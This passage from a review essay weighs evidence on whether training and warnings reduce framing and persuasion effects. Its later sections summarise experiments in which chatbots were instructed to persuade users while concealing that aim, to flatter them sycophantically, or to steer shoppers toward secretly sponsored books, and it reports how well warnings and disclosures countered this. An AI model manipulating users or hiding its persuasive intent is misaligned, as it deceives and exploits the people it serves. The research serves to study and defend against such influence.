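Random assignment does allow a comparison between the game and the video, and in the first experiment the game was clearly more effective. But it also took twice as long, so its advantage might come from the extra half hour rather than from the feedback. In another of Rhodes and colleagues' experiments, two games were more effective than a video on the same biases immediately after training, but 12 weeks later none of the games were.

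### A test the students did not see coming

People who fill in a follow-up questionnaire from a bias study know what the researchers are looking for, a reminder that patients in a consultation don't get. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore hid their test in ordinary coursework. They offered the missing-neighbour game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, as free training in managerial decisions. The test was a business case in the students' regular classes that no syllabus had announced. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody mentioned a connection. Of the 290 students analysed, 182 had played the game before working on the case and 108 had not.

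The case puts the student in charge of a car racing team that must either race, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. Its structure copies the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, and it seems inconclusive on its own. Students have to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The game had taught the same principle with different material. In one exercise, a baker replaces the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. The player learns to test whether the honey was responsible by baking the cake again with sugar and changing nothing else.

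Most students in both groups made the worse choice, which was to race, but the share was lower among trained students (58.8%) than untrained students (72.2%). Sellier and colleagues describe this as a 29% reduction, but the two percentages give a reduction of 19%, the figure Korteling and colleagues report.

The students picked their own sessions, so the assignment wasn't random, and keener students may have signed up earlier. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. They also compared students who had played within a day before the case with those who played within a day after it. The gap was larger among these students, at 50% against 86%. This makes a selection effect less likely, although the comparison included only 50 people.

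The study is better evidence that the training carried over to a new case than that its effect lasted. Students who had played 11 days before the case chose to race 57% of the time, and those who had played six or seven weeks before did so 63% of the time. The difference between these groups could easily be due to chance. But only 57 students had the longer gap, and their nine-point advantage over untrained students could also be due to chance.

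The students also wrote down their reasons. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained ones (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07) and about as many against it. According to Wall and colleagues, a frame works by changing which arguments come to mind and in what order, so training that reduces one-sided arguments might weaken that effect. Sellier and colleagues warn, though, that the students may have written these reasons to justify a choice they had already made.

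Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned only a narrow trick, looking for contrary evidence when testing a hypothesis, and that their thinking was otherwise as biased as before. That may be right, but a trick could be enough for equivalency framing. A patient who always asks "and what is that the other way round?" does not need better general judgment to see both versions. Emphasis framing is harder because no single question brings out everything a speaker has not emphasized.

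### Training aimed at framing itself

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training. They found 12 studies containing 17 experiments, only one of which covered framing. Aczel, Bago and colleagues ran that experiment with 154 Hungarian university students and reported it in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015).

The trial compared two ways of teaching students about ten biases in a three-hour session. Awareness training was a presentation that explained each bias, gave a real-life example and suggested ways to avoid it. Analogical training asked small groups to compare stories that looked different and work out which bias they shared. The students then recalled or imagined occasions when they might commit the bias themselves, and planned what to do about it. The idea for analogical training came from research on negotiation.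 In one study, management students who learned bargaining principles by comparing cases were nearly three times as likely to use them in a real bargaining exercise as students who only read the cases.

One group of 50 students received analogical training on framing and awareness training on most of the other biases. Another 50 received the reverse, and 54 received no training. All took an online test the day before the session and a different version four weeks after it.

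Neither kind of training produced a significant gain on framing (p = 0.59). If the training did nothing, differences at least this large would turn up by chance 59% of the time. The only improvement was in a combined score for four statistical errors, such as forgetting that small samples are less reliable than large ones, and only the analogical group did reliably better than the untrained students.

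This is weak evidence that training against framing fails. The test had one item per bias, scored right or wrong. With about 50 students in each group and half answering correctly at the start, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 20 percentage points. If training had helped one student in seven, the trial would probably have missed it. Framing was also one of ten topics, so the students can't have spent long on it.

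Aczel and colleagues offer an explanation for the pattern that would apply to framing even in a larger trial. Some errors happen because people lack knowledge that a lesson can supply, such as the rules about sample size, which few people know without instruction. Others, including framing errors, happen because people don't use knowledge they already have, such as how to subtract 200 from 600.

If so, statistics courses should do more for statistical errors than for framing. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, 2020) gave a questionnaire to second-year medical students and residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) in Argentina before and after their compulsory biostatistics course. The students' course lasted a semester and the residents' two months. Both covered probability, sampling and effect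 size, and neither referred to the questionnaire. The questionnaire was completed by 79 students and 93 residents.

One question was a version of the disease problem about a flu epidemic. Before the course, 27% of the students chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 41% when they read about deaths, a framing gap of 14 points. Afterwards the shares were 41% and 37%, so the gap had disappeared. Among the residents, the gap was 13 points before the course and 12 after.

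Results for the other questions were just as mixed. Describing a drug's effect in positive or negative terms changed the students' ratings by 0.65 standard deviations before the course and 0.55 after. For the residents, the difference grew from 0.71 to 1.03. In a question about diet, stressing either the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting influenced the residents about half as much after the course, but it had never reliably influenced the students. By far the largest gain was on a question about large and small hospitals, which 22% of the students answered correctly before the course and 61% after. Borracci and colleagues count this as a framing question, but it tests whether people know that small samples vary more, which the course taught.

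Even the students' success on the flu problem is uncertain. Everyone answered both wordings in the same questionnaire, so some may have spotted the connection and matched their answers. With only 79 students, the original 14-point gap could have been due to chance. The study had no untrained group, and because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not track individuals from one test to the next. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from a semester of statistics. The evidence that a shorter course protects doctors, who choose the words that patients hear, is more mixed. The residents improved on some questions, such as the one about diet, but not on the flu problem or the drug rating. Clinical experience alone does not seem to protect doctors. Morewedge and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which physicians, like patients, reversed their preferences depending on whether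 they saw survival rates or death rates.

### Why practice with feedback matters

A lesson can appear to work and still leave people as inconsistent as before. The best demonstration comes from financial education. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021) described the same future payment to people in two ways. The simple description might be $20 in 36 days, and the complex one the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily, which also comes to about $20. For each description, participants reported how much money they would consider just as good if they received it immediately. Someone who understood the investment would give the same sum both times, so the gap between the two sums measures how much the description misled them. Among people without training in compound interest, the gap averaged about 25 cents for every dollar of the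 payment.

The researchers made a video on compound interest based on a popular investment guide. In one experiment, with 215 people in the main comparison, participants only watched the video. In another, with 348 people, they also answered practice questions after each part and got feedback from the program on their mistakes. Control groups received lessons of similar length on other financial topics.

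| | Video only | Video with practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on compound interest, control group | 39% | 37% |
| Correct answers on compound interest, trained group | 68% | 69% |
| Rise in valuation of the investment, per dollar | 14 cents | 15 cents |
| Distance between the two valuations, control group | 24 cents | 26 cents |
| Fall in that distance through training | 1.5 cents (not significant) | 7 cents |

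The lesson with practice and feedback reduced the average distance between people's valuations of the investment and the correct value by 28%, while the video alone hardly changed it. The video raised almost everyone's valuations, including those of people who had already judged the investment correctly or overvalued it, so it helped some people and harmed others. With practice and feedback, only people who had undervalued the investment raised their valuations. The usual standards did not show this difference. People passed the test after either lesson, and their higher valuations looked like progress because most people underestimate compound interest.

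Ambuehl and colleagues then split the video in two. The version that kept the exhortations, including a line attributed to Albert Einstein about the power of compound interest, raised valuations about as much as the full video but taught viewers almost nothing. The version that kept the substance improved test scores but barely changed valuations. This suggests that the full video changed people's behaviour largely through its exhortations rather than through what it taught them.

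Training against framing could go wrong in the same way. Teaching patients that doctors tend to make operations sound safer than they are would make every patient more reluctant, which would help those whom the surgeon had made too hopeful and harm those who were already too afraid. Evaluators who measured whether patients had become more cautious would call the lesson a success. To find out whether it had improved judgment, they would have to give patients both descriptions and see whether the answers had moved closer together.

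The evidence for the advantage of practice comes from comparing two experiments run four years apart with different volunteers, since nobody randomly assigned people to practise or not. Both experiments also measured the effects in the same session as the lesson. Compound interest is also harder than most frames, because many people can't do the calculation. Practice may help more when people don't know how to do a calculation than when they don't think to do it.

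### How quickly protection wears off

The most detailed measurements of how training effects fade come from research on misinformation, where the usual training is called inoculation. A trainer warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example, and explains what is wrong with it. Inoculation is closer to training against emphasis framing than against equivalency framing. Many of its lessons cover techniques such as emotional language, which can slant a true story as well as a false one. Equivalency framing describes things accurately in other words, whereas inoculation deals with false or misleading messages.

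*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people. In one, people read a short text warning them about false claims that scientists disagree over climate change, and later saw a misleading petition that made this claim. In another, people played Bad News, a game in which they learn six common misinformation techniques by spreading invented misinformation on a simulated social network. Some people in each of these two experiments got a booster after eight or nine days, either the same text again or a new version of the game. The table gives the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations.

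| Training | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days and more than 60% in a month. The game lost more than two thirds of its effect in nine days, and its booster did not reliably restore it. The other three experiments tested a short video on misleading emotional language, the technique closest to framing. Maertens and colleagues conclude that videos, like texts, can remain effective for a month.

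People may lose their resistance because they forget the lesson or because they stop caring about being misled. Maertens and colleagues measured both. The text booster greatly improved people's memory of the original message but did not change their motivation to resist. Across the experiments, memory was the best predictor of how long the protection lasted. This suggests that repeating a lesson's content will preserve resistance better than repeating warnings about the danger of manipulation.

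Transfer can also fade, perhaps sooner than the lesson itself. In an experiment that Aczel and colleagues describe, people learned about sample size through examples from one field. They reasoned equally well about that field and another immediately afterwards, but two weeks later they did better in the field they had studied. A patient who practised on survival rates might likewise keep noticing how those are framed long after she had stopped applying the lesson to interest rates or election leaflets.

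The decay in the Bad News experiment is hard to reconcile with the results of the detective games, which seemed to keep three quarters of their effect for two or three months. The detective games took much longer to play, which may explain some of the difference, but testing may explain more. In an earlier study by Maertens and colleagues, summarised in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the effect of a 15-minute misinformation game was gone after two months, but it remained intact for three months when people took repeated tests in between. Everyone who played a detective game took a full test right after it, and those tests may have worked as boosters. If so, the results show how well training lasts when trainees are tested repeatedly.

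The effects of much longer courses may last without that. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports that a college class in critical thinking reduced several biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and that the reductions persisted for at least 16 months after the class ended. These results are unusually strong. The largest recent synthesis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), pooled 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. A news summary, *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?*, describes the average improvement as small but statistically significant. *Change my mind* (2025), the announcement from the University of Queensland, one of the universities involved, goes further and claims that training can reverse erroneous thinking.

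Korteling and colleagues are more sceptical of the retention studies. No study in their review followed people for longer than 12 weeks, only Sellier and colleagues tested behaviour outside the training setting, and researchers may have left failed programmes unpublished. They conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, and they want trials that last at least a year. For framing, that conclusion seems fair, perhaps even generous, since the only trial in their review to include it found no gain.

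Everyday life also gives people little of the feedback they need to keep the skill. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well because they find out the next day whether it rained. People who take an adviser's recommendation every week often encounter framing, but they almost never learn what they would have chosen if the adviser had worded it differently.

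## Do warnings and training work when the adviser is an AI?

People talking to a chatbot rarely get that kind of feedback either. Researchers who want to protect them have mostly returned to simple measures, such as a warning, a label or a short lesson just before they start typing. In 2026, several teams tested such measures in randomized experiments, some with thousands of participants.

Nearly all of these experiments measured persuasion, meaning how far an AI system moved someone's opinion or choice, so they are much more relevant to emphasis framing than to equivalency framing.

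### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you

The usual reason to expect warnings to work is the persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model holds that people reinterpret an influence attempt once they recognise the tactic behind it. A shopper who hears that a sofa is the store's most popular takes this as information. If she then learns that the salesman earns double commission on it, she reinterprets the remark as a sales pitch and starts looking for reasons to disagree.

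A forewarning tries to make people recognise, before the pitch begins, that the other party means to persuade them. Psychologists were already studying forewarnings in the 1970s, and in 2003 Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn pooled the experiments in two meta-analyses. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites this research for the principle that people resist once they recognise this intent. Inoculation also has a good record, though mostly against fixed messages such as posts and videos.

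The theory implies that a warning is useless when people already know what it says. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, research on sponsored posts supports this: a disclosure changes people's responses when it reveals an intention they had not guessed, and adds little when the intention is obvious. A warning also works only if people notice it, understand it and act on it, and *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes how people stop noticing warnings that are repeated. A disclaimer such as "this may be inaccurate" may even reassure people, because they can take it as a sign that the system is honest.

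### When the AI argues a case

Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments. In one, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Participants rated their positions from 0 to 100, exchanged at least three messages with the chatbot, and rated their positions again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against each participant's initial position, or in a random direction if the participant started near the middle.

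Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". This is in effect a warning about emphasis framing. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

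The warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. Naming the chatbot's side made no detectable difference, perhaps because people can tell which side it is on after exchanging three messages with it. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance.

The 48% may overstate the benefit, because it averages percentages across topics on which people moved by very different amounts. Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points on average. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the effects in points, warnings reduced that movement by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so neither fraction is exact. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers only political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments. Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently when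 a chatbot is trying to change a factual belief.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested what a warning has to contain. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. The study ran in the week before 2 August 2026, when the European Union's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. One group saw a card and a permanent banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Another group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including which side to argue, what method to use and the order to conceal its purpose.

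| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because participants already knew what it disclosed. In every group, 98% or 99% knew that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who read the instructions were more aware afterwards that somebody had tried to persuade them. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as colder, but they were not reliably angrier. The persuasion knowledge model predicts these results, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring attitudes, so they cannot show that it caused the smaller shift in attitudes.

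The experiment also doesn't show which part of the disclosure mattered. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no disclosure had some reason to expect persuasion. Perhaps readers became wary because they learned that the AI had been told to hide its aim. The disclosure also worked because it was true. Outside an experiment, someone would have to require the campaign to publish its real instructions before readers could use them to resist.

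*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests a lesson instead, a game called LLMimic that takes about 15 minutes. The player acts as a language model in training. She predicts the next word of a sentence, imitates sample answers to questions, and then picks which of two acceptable replies a scoring system would reward. Her score changes with each choice, and a short explanation follows. Some of the material covers persuasion, such as how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details.

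The experiment randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another asked for money without any cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while favouring certain hotels labelled "Featured". No real money changed hands.

Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot was steering them to do than people who watched the video. The share who complied would fall by less than 42%. For example, if half of the people who watched the video had complied, 37% of the players would have. The result was only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the confidence interval runs from a very large benefit to almost none.

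The game also raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. So the changes in AI literacy and trust that Fan and colleagues measured don't explain why players complied less. The researchers suspect a subtler change in how people respond to persuasion. Another possibility is that playing a game about manipulative chatbots led people to guess the next chatbot's purpose. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they need a more closely matched control group.

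### When the AI agrees, recommends or drafts

A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with or flatter its user, gives her nothing to argue against. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o. Its instructions were to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Above the chat, people saw one of four things:

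- no label;
- a statement that the chatbot was AI;
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The two detailed warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their belief in its objectivity and their interest in using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. Simply stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome.

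Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, a feeling the warnings did not reduce. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves.

The paper's title is slightly stronger than its data support. Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. For people's belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals for the two detailed warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may therefore still have a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the 0.25 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for disclosing a chatbot's instructions.

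Other experiments show the same gap between what people think of an AI system and how much it influences them. Wei and colleagues had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. After people learned of this, they rated the chatbot less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions, and that a short lesson on AI did not make people rely less on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

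Training can also change what people type, so that the chatbot has less to agree with. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested this with 60 people with little chatbot experience. Participants ranked items for imaginary survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final ranking. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, and the other learned strategies against sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of their prompts and asking for criticism.

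The second group's chatbot became much less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same rank, but it carried over as many of the user's mistakes in total, and the final rankings were no more accurate. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. It also shows that framing can pass from user to adviser. The way a person describes her problem shapes the advice, and she may then take that advice as independent confirmation.

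A shopping assistant has more opportunity to steer people because it chooses what to show them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers of e-books choose a book from a real catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants then said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had promoted. Anyone who reported no steering scored zero for accuracy.

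| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

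The warning and labels roughly doubled people's accuracy, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The true reduction might be as large as about 12 percentage points, roughly a third of the 34 points that active persuasion had added. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, whose own experiment on warnings is described below, cite another study in which people correctly identified the steering but still often picked the promoted product.

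After the experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. When they learned which books had been promoted, about 5% of those who had talked to a persuading chatbot switched from the book to the dollar. Most who had kept their book still wanted it. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the persuasion went deep. But they had picked the sponsored books at random, so the promoted books were on average as good as the rest, and a reader who likes the sound of a free novel loses little by keeping it. Telling people that a pension or an operation had been promoted might have more effect.

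Influence is hardest to see when the AI system suggests words for the user's own writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed what these people wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

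Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a follow-up study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions shifted their views towards them, and most noticed neither the bias nor the shift. Williams-Ceci says in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the team therefore expected a simple alert to help. In a second experiment, they warned some people beforehand that the suggestions were biased and debriefed others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

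### Why warnings might work only against arguments

Much of this evidence fits the explanation that warnings help when a chatbot argues openly, but fail when it agrees with the user, selects her options or suggests text as she writes. A user who hears an argument knows which claims are the chatbot's and can answer them. When the chatbot agrees with her, she already held the conclusion, and when she accepts a suggested sentence, it becomes part of her own essay. Baumer and colleagues' work on highlighted phrases is consistent with this, since drawing attention to an influence helps only if people regard it as unwanted.

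Across four of the six main experiments, the effect of warnings or disclosures varied with the kind of influence. They reduced the effect of political arguments in Orchinik and Rand's experiments and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, but did little against flattery or autocomplete. LLMimic is harder to classify because its two chatbots that asked for money argued openly, while its hotel assistant steered people mainly by selection. People who played the LLMimic game complied less with all three, but the groups of about 45 people were too small to show whether the game worked better against one kind of influence than another.

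The shopping experiment does not fit this explanation well. If selection were the source of the influence, showing the sponsored books first should have been enough, but that changed choices very little. What the chatbot said about the books had a large effect, even on people who knew that it would promote some of them. The explanation could still hold if a warning helps only people who already have an opinion on the subject. In both political experiments, people had just recorded their own position on a scale, while someone looking for a novel usually has no position to defend. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the disclosure worked about equally well whether people had started out for or against the policy, so having a view may be enough, even if it does not oppose the argument.

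The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*. They built a program that monitors a chatbot conversation and alerts the user, through an animated dog, when it detects manipulation such as flattery, favouritism towards a brand or unrequested content. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use these tactics.

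A briefing before the conversation did not significantly reduce how often people followed the slanted recommendations. Alerts at the moment of manipulation lowered the rate from 71.7% with no protection to 53.7%, even though warnings are supposed to fail against flattery and selection. When people also had to type a response to each alert, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from the rate with no protection or with alerts alone.

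The result needs to be replicated, since each group had only about 30 people. It suggests that a warning tied to a particular message can work when a general one does not. This fits LeBoeuf and Shafir's point that people follow their own rules when something shows them that a rule applies. But the "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment also marked particular items, and they had little effect.

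The alerts did not make people better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages, although flattery produced the highest compliance of any tactic. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that people also fail to notice the influence of AI summaries, which affected participants even when they had marked the summaries as unhelpful. The summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants thought. Encouraging scepticism does not help people who are already sceptical but do not know what influenced them.

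No experiment has yet kept the warning the same while varying the form of influence, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess. If it is right, equivalency framing is hard to counter with warnings. A patient who reads that 90% of people survive an operation hasn't been given an argument, and she often has no settled view that the number contradicts.

### Resisting everything is not discernment

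Orchinik and Rand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and Ibrahim and colleagues tested only chatbots instructed to persuade or flatter, so none could measure discernment.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* comes closer, because its chatbot had a sound case. The experiment recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on one of six policy questions, and instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. This made the chatbot less persuasive, so they were less likely to learn from a message that was probably right.

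Fan and colleagues concede the same problem with LLMimic, which reduced compliance with the charity's chatbot as well as with the one that asked for money without a cause. They find it encouraging that, among people who agreed to pay, players gave more than viewers to the charity (about $72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 versus $61). But these comparisons cover only the people the chatbots had persuaded, a group that may differ between players and viewers. Players also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful, which Fan and colleagues read as a sign of discernment. But the assistant was favouring certain hotels, and by their own count its most common tactic was biased information, so the higher rating could equally mean that the players had lowered their guard.

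A single compliance rate mixes together how often people follow an AI's advice and how well they can tell when to follow it, so a proper measure separates the two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for several ways of presenting AI advice that was correct in 75% of cases. With one presentation, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a difference of 11.6 points. With another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a difference of 12.8 points. The presentation changed how much people followed the AI but hardly changed how well they could tell when to follow it. A warning could easily have the reverse effect, making people follow less of both the correct and the wrong advice while hardly changing how well they tell them apart.

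None of the experiments measured retention either, because they all tested people in the same session as the warning or lesson. People don't need to remember a banner or an alert, since the platform can show it every time, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may grow used to their disclosure. LLMimic is meant to have a lasting effect, and Fan and colleagues call for longer studies of whether it does. The effects of the misinformation games that Maertens and colleagues studied faded quickly, which is a reason for doubt.

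### The nearest test of equivalency framing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings or training reduce framing effects when the adviser is an AI, and none of the interventions above was designed for that setting. A direct test would not be hard to design. A chatbot could describe the same operation to some people by its survival rate and to others by its death rate. Researchers would warn or train half of each group, then compare the framing gap with and without the intervention.

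The closest study is *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which described the accuracy of the AI system itself in two equivalent ways. In the first of three experiments, 175 students played doctors deciding from the colours in a tissue sample whether a patient had an invented disease, a task that was easy to do alone. They judged 60 samples while seeing suggestions from a simulated AI system that always made the same type of mistake, then 25 more without it. Beforehand, one group read that the system was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

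The students who read about errors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions. They also picked up less of the system's bias, which carried over into the judgments they made alone. Since the two statements are equivalent, this is a framing effect. It protected people here, so training against framing could have removed that protection. The effect may depend on the task, because Vicente and Matute cite other research in which the positive and negative wordings affected trust and reliance equally.

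Their second experiment, with 198 people, replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can make errors and be biased. The warning also reduced how much of the bias people absorbed. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI, and people who had the AI system and the warning still made more mistakes than that group.

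## What can advisers be required to do about framing, and does it work?

Some of Vicente and Matute's students resisted more of the AI system's mistakes because of the wording the researchers used to describe its accuracy. Whoever chooses the wording can therefore protect people who have had no training. Rules for advisers are meant to make that protection reliable by restricting what advisers may say, prescribing how they say it, or requiring them to explain their choice of words.

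### Five kinds of rule

Suppose a 40-year-old man has high blood pressure but no other risk factors, and his doctor tells him, "This tablet cuts your risk of a heart attack or stroke by a fifth, so I would start today." The statement about the risk is true, but it describes the benefit in the way that makes it sound largest. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010), which reports a trial described below, uses figures in which 70 of 1,000 such men will develop serious heart or artery disease within ten years without the tablet, and 56 will with it. That is a fifth fewer, but it is also a difference of only 14 men in 1,000, so about 71 men would have to take the tablet for ten years to spare one of them.

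The table shows how she might speak under five different rules.

| Rule | The advice, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Do not exploit frames | "This tablet lowers your risk of a heart attack or stroke. Your risk is already low, so the benefit is small." |
| Use a fixed format | "Of 1,000 men like you, 70 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years without the tablet, and 56 with it." |
| Show more than one wording | The same, and then: "So 930 will have neither without the tablet, and 944 with it." |
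| Name the frame and the reason for it | "I am counting the men who fall ill because they are the ones the tablet can help. The benefit looks bigger this way than if I count the men who stay well." |
| Restate a loaded question before answering | The patient asks why he should be stuck on pills for life. "You are asking whether a benefit of this size is worth a daily tablet and its side effects. Here are the figures for both." |

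A ban on exploiting frames is the broadest rule, since it applies to tone, emphasis and omission as well as numbers. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector would have to show that the adviser chose a frame for its effect. A doctor could defend "cuts your risk by a fifth" as the figure in the medical journals.

A fixed format is the easiest requirement to enforce, because anyone can check whether the adviser gave absolute numbers out of 1,000 over ten years. But it applies only to facts that come as numbers, and whoever sets the format chooses a frame for every patient. For example, the tablet looks better when the format counts the men who fall ill than when it counts the men who stay well.

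When an adviser names the frame, the patient has a reason to think of the other wording without having to spot the frame himself. This is similar to disclosing a chatbot's instructions, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, except that it reveals a choice of words rather than a plan to persuade.

Requiring advisers to restate the question addresses framing that comes from the patient. If a patient asks why they should be "stuck on pills" and the adviser simply answers, the adviser accepts that taking them is a misfortune. Koyuturk and colleagues found that chatbots carry over mistakes from the way users describe their problems, so this rule may matter more for AI advisers than for doctors.

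### Rules that already exist

Medicine has the most specific rules. Hospitals and health services give patients decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help them compare treatments. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration, a group of researchers, clinicians and patients, published a checklist for these aids in 2006. It asks developers to compare outcomes using the same denominator and time period, and to use both positive and negative frames, for example by showing both survival and death rates. The checklist is a quality standard, and developers who ignore it do not usually break a law.

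Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has a fixed format for the plain-language summaries of its reviews. Authors do not have to include numbers, but if they do, they must present them consistently, as absolute effects and as natural frequencies, such as "4 out of 10 people" (Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues, 2020, *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*).

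AI companies have written broader rules for their own systems. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 version, OpenAI bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. It also wants the assistant to describe significant views fairly on topics where people disagree. Under a separate clause on sycophancy, the factual part of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrased the question, which comes close to a rule about loaded questions.

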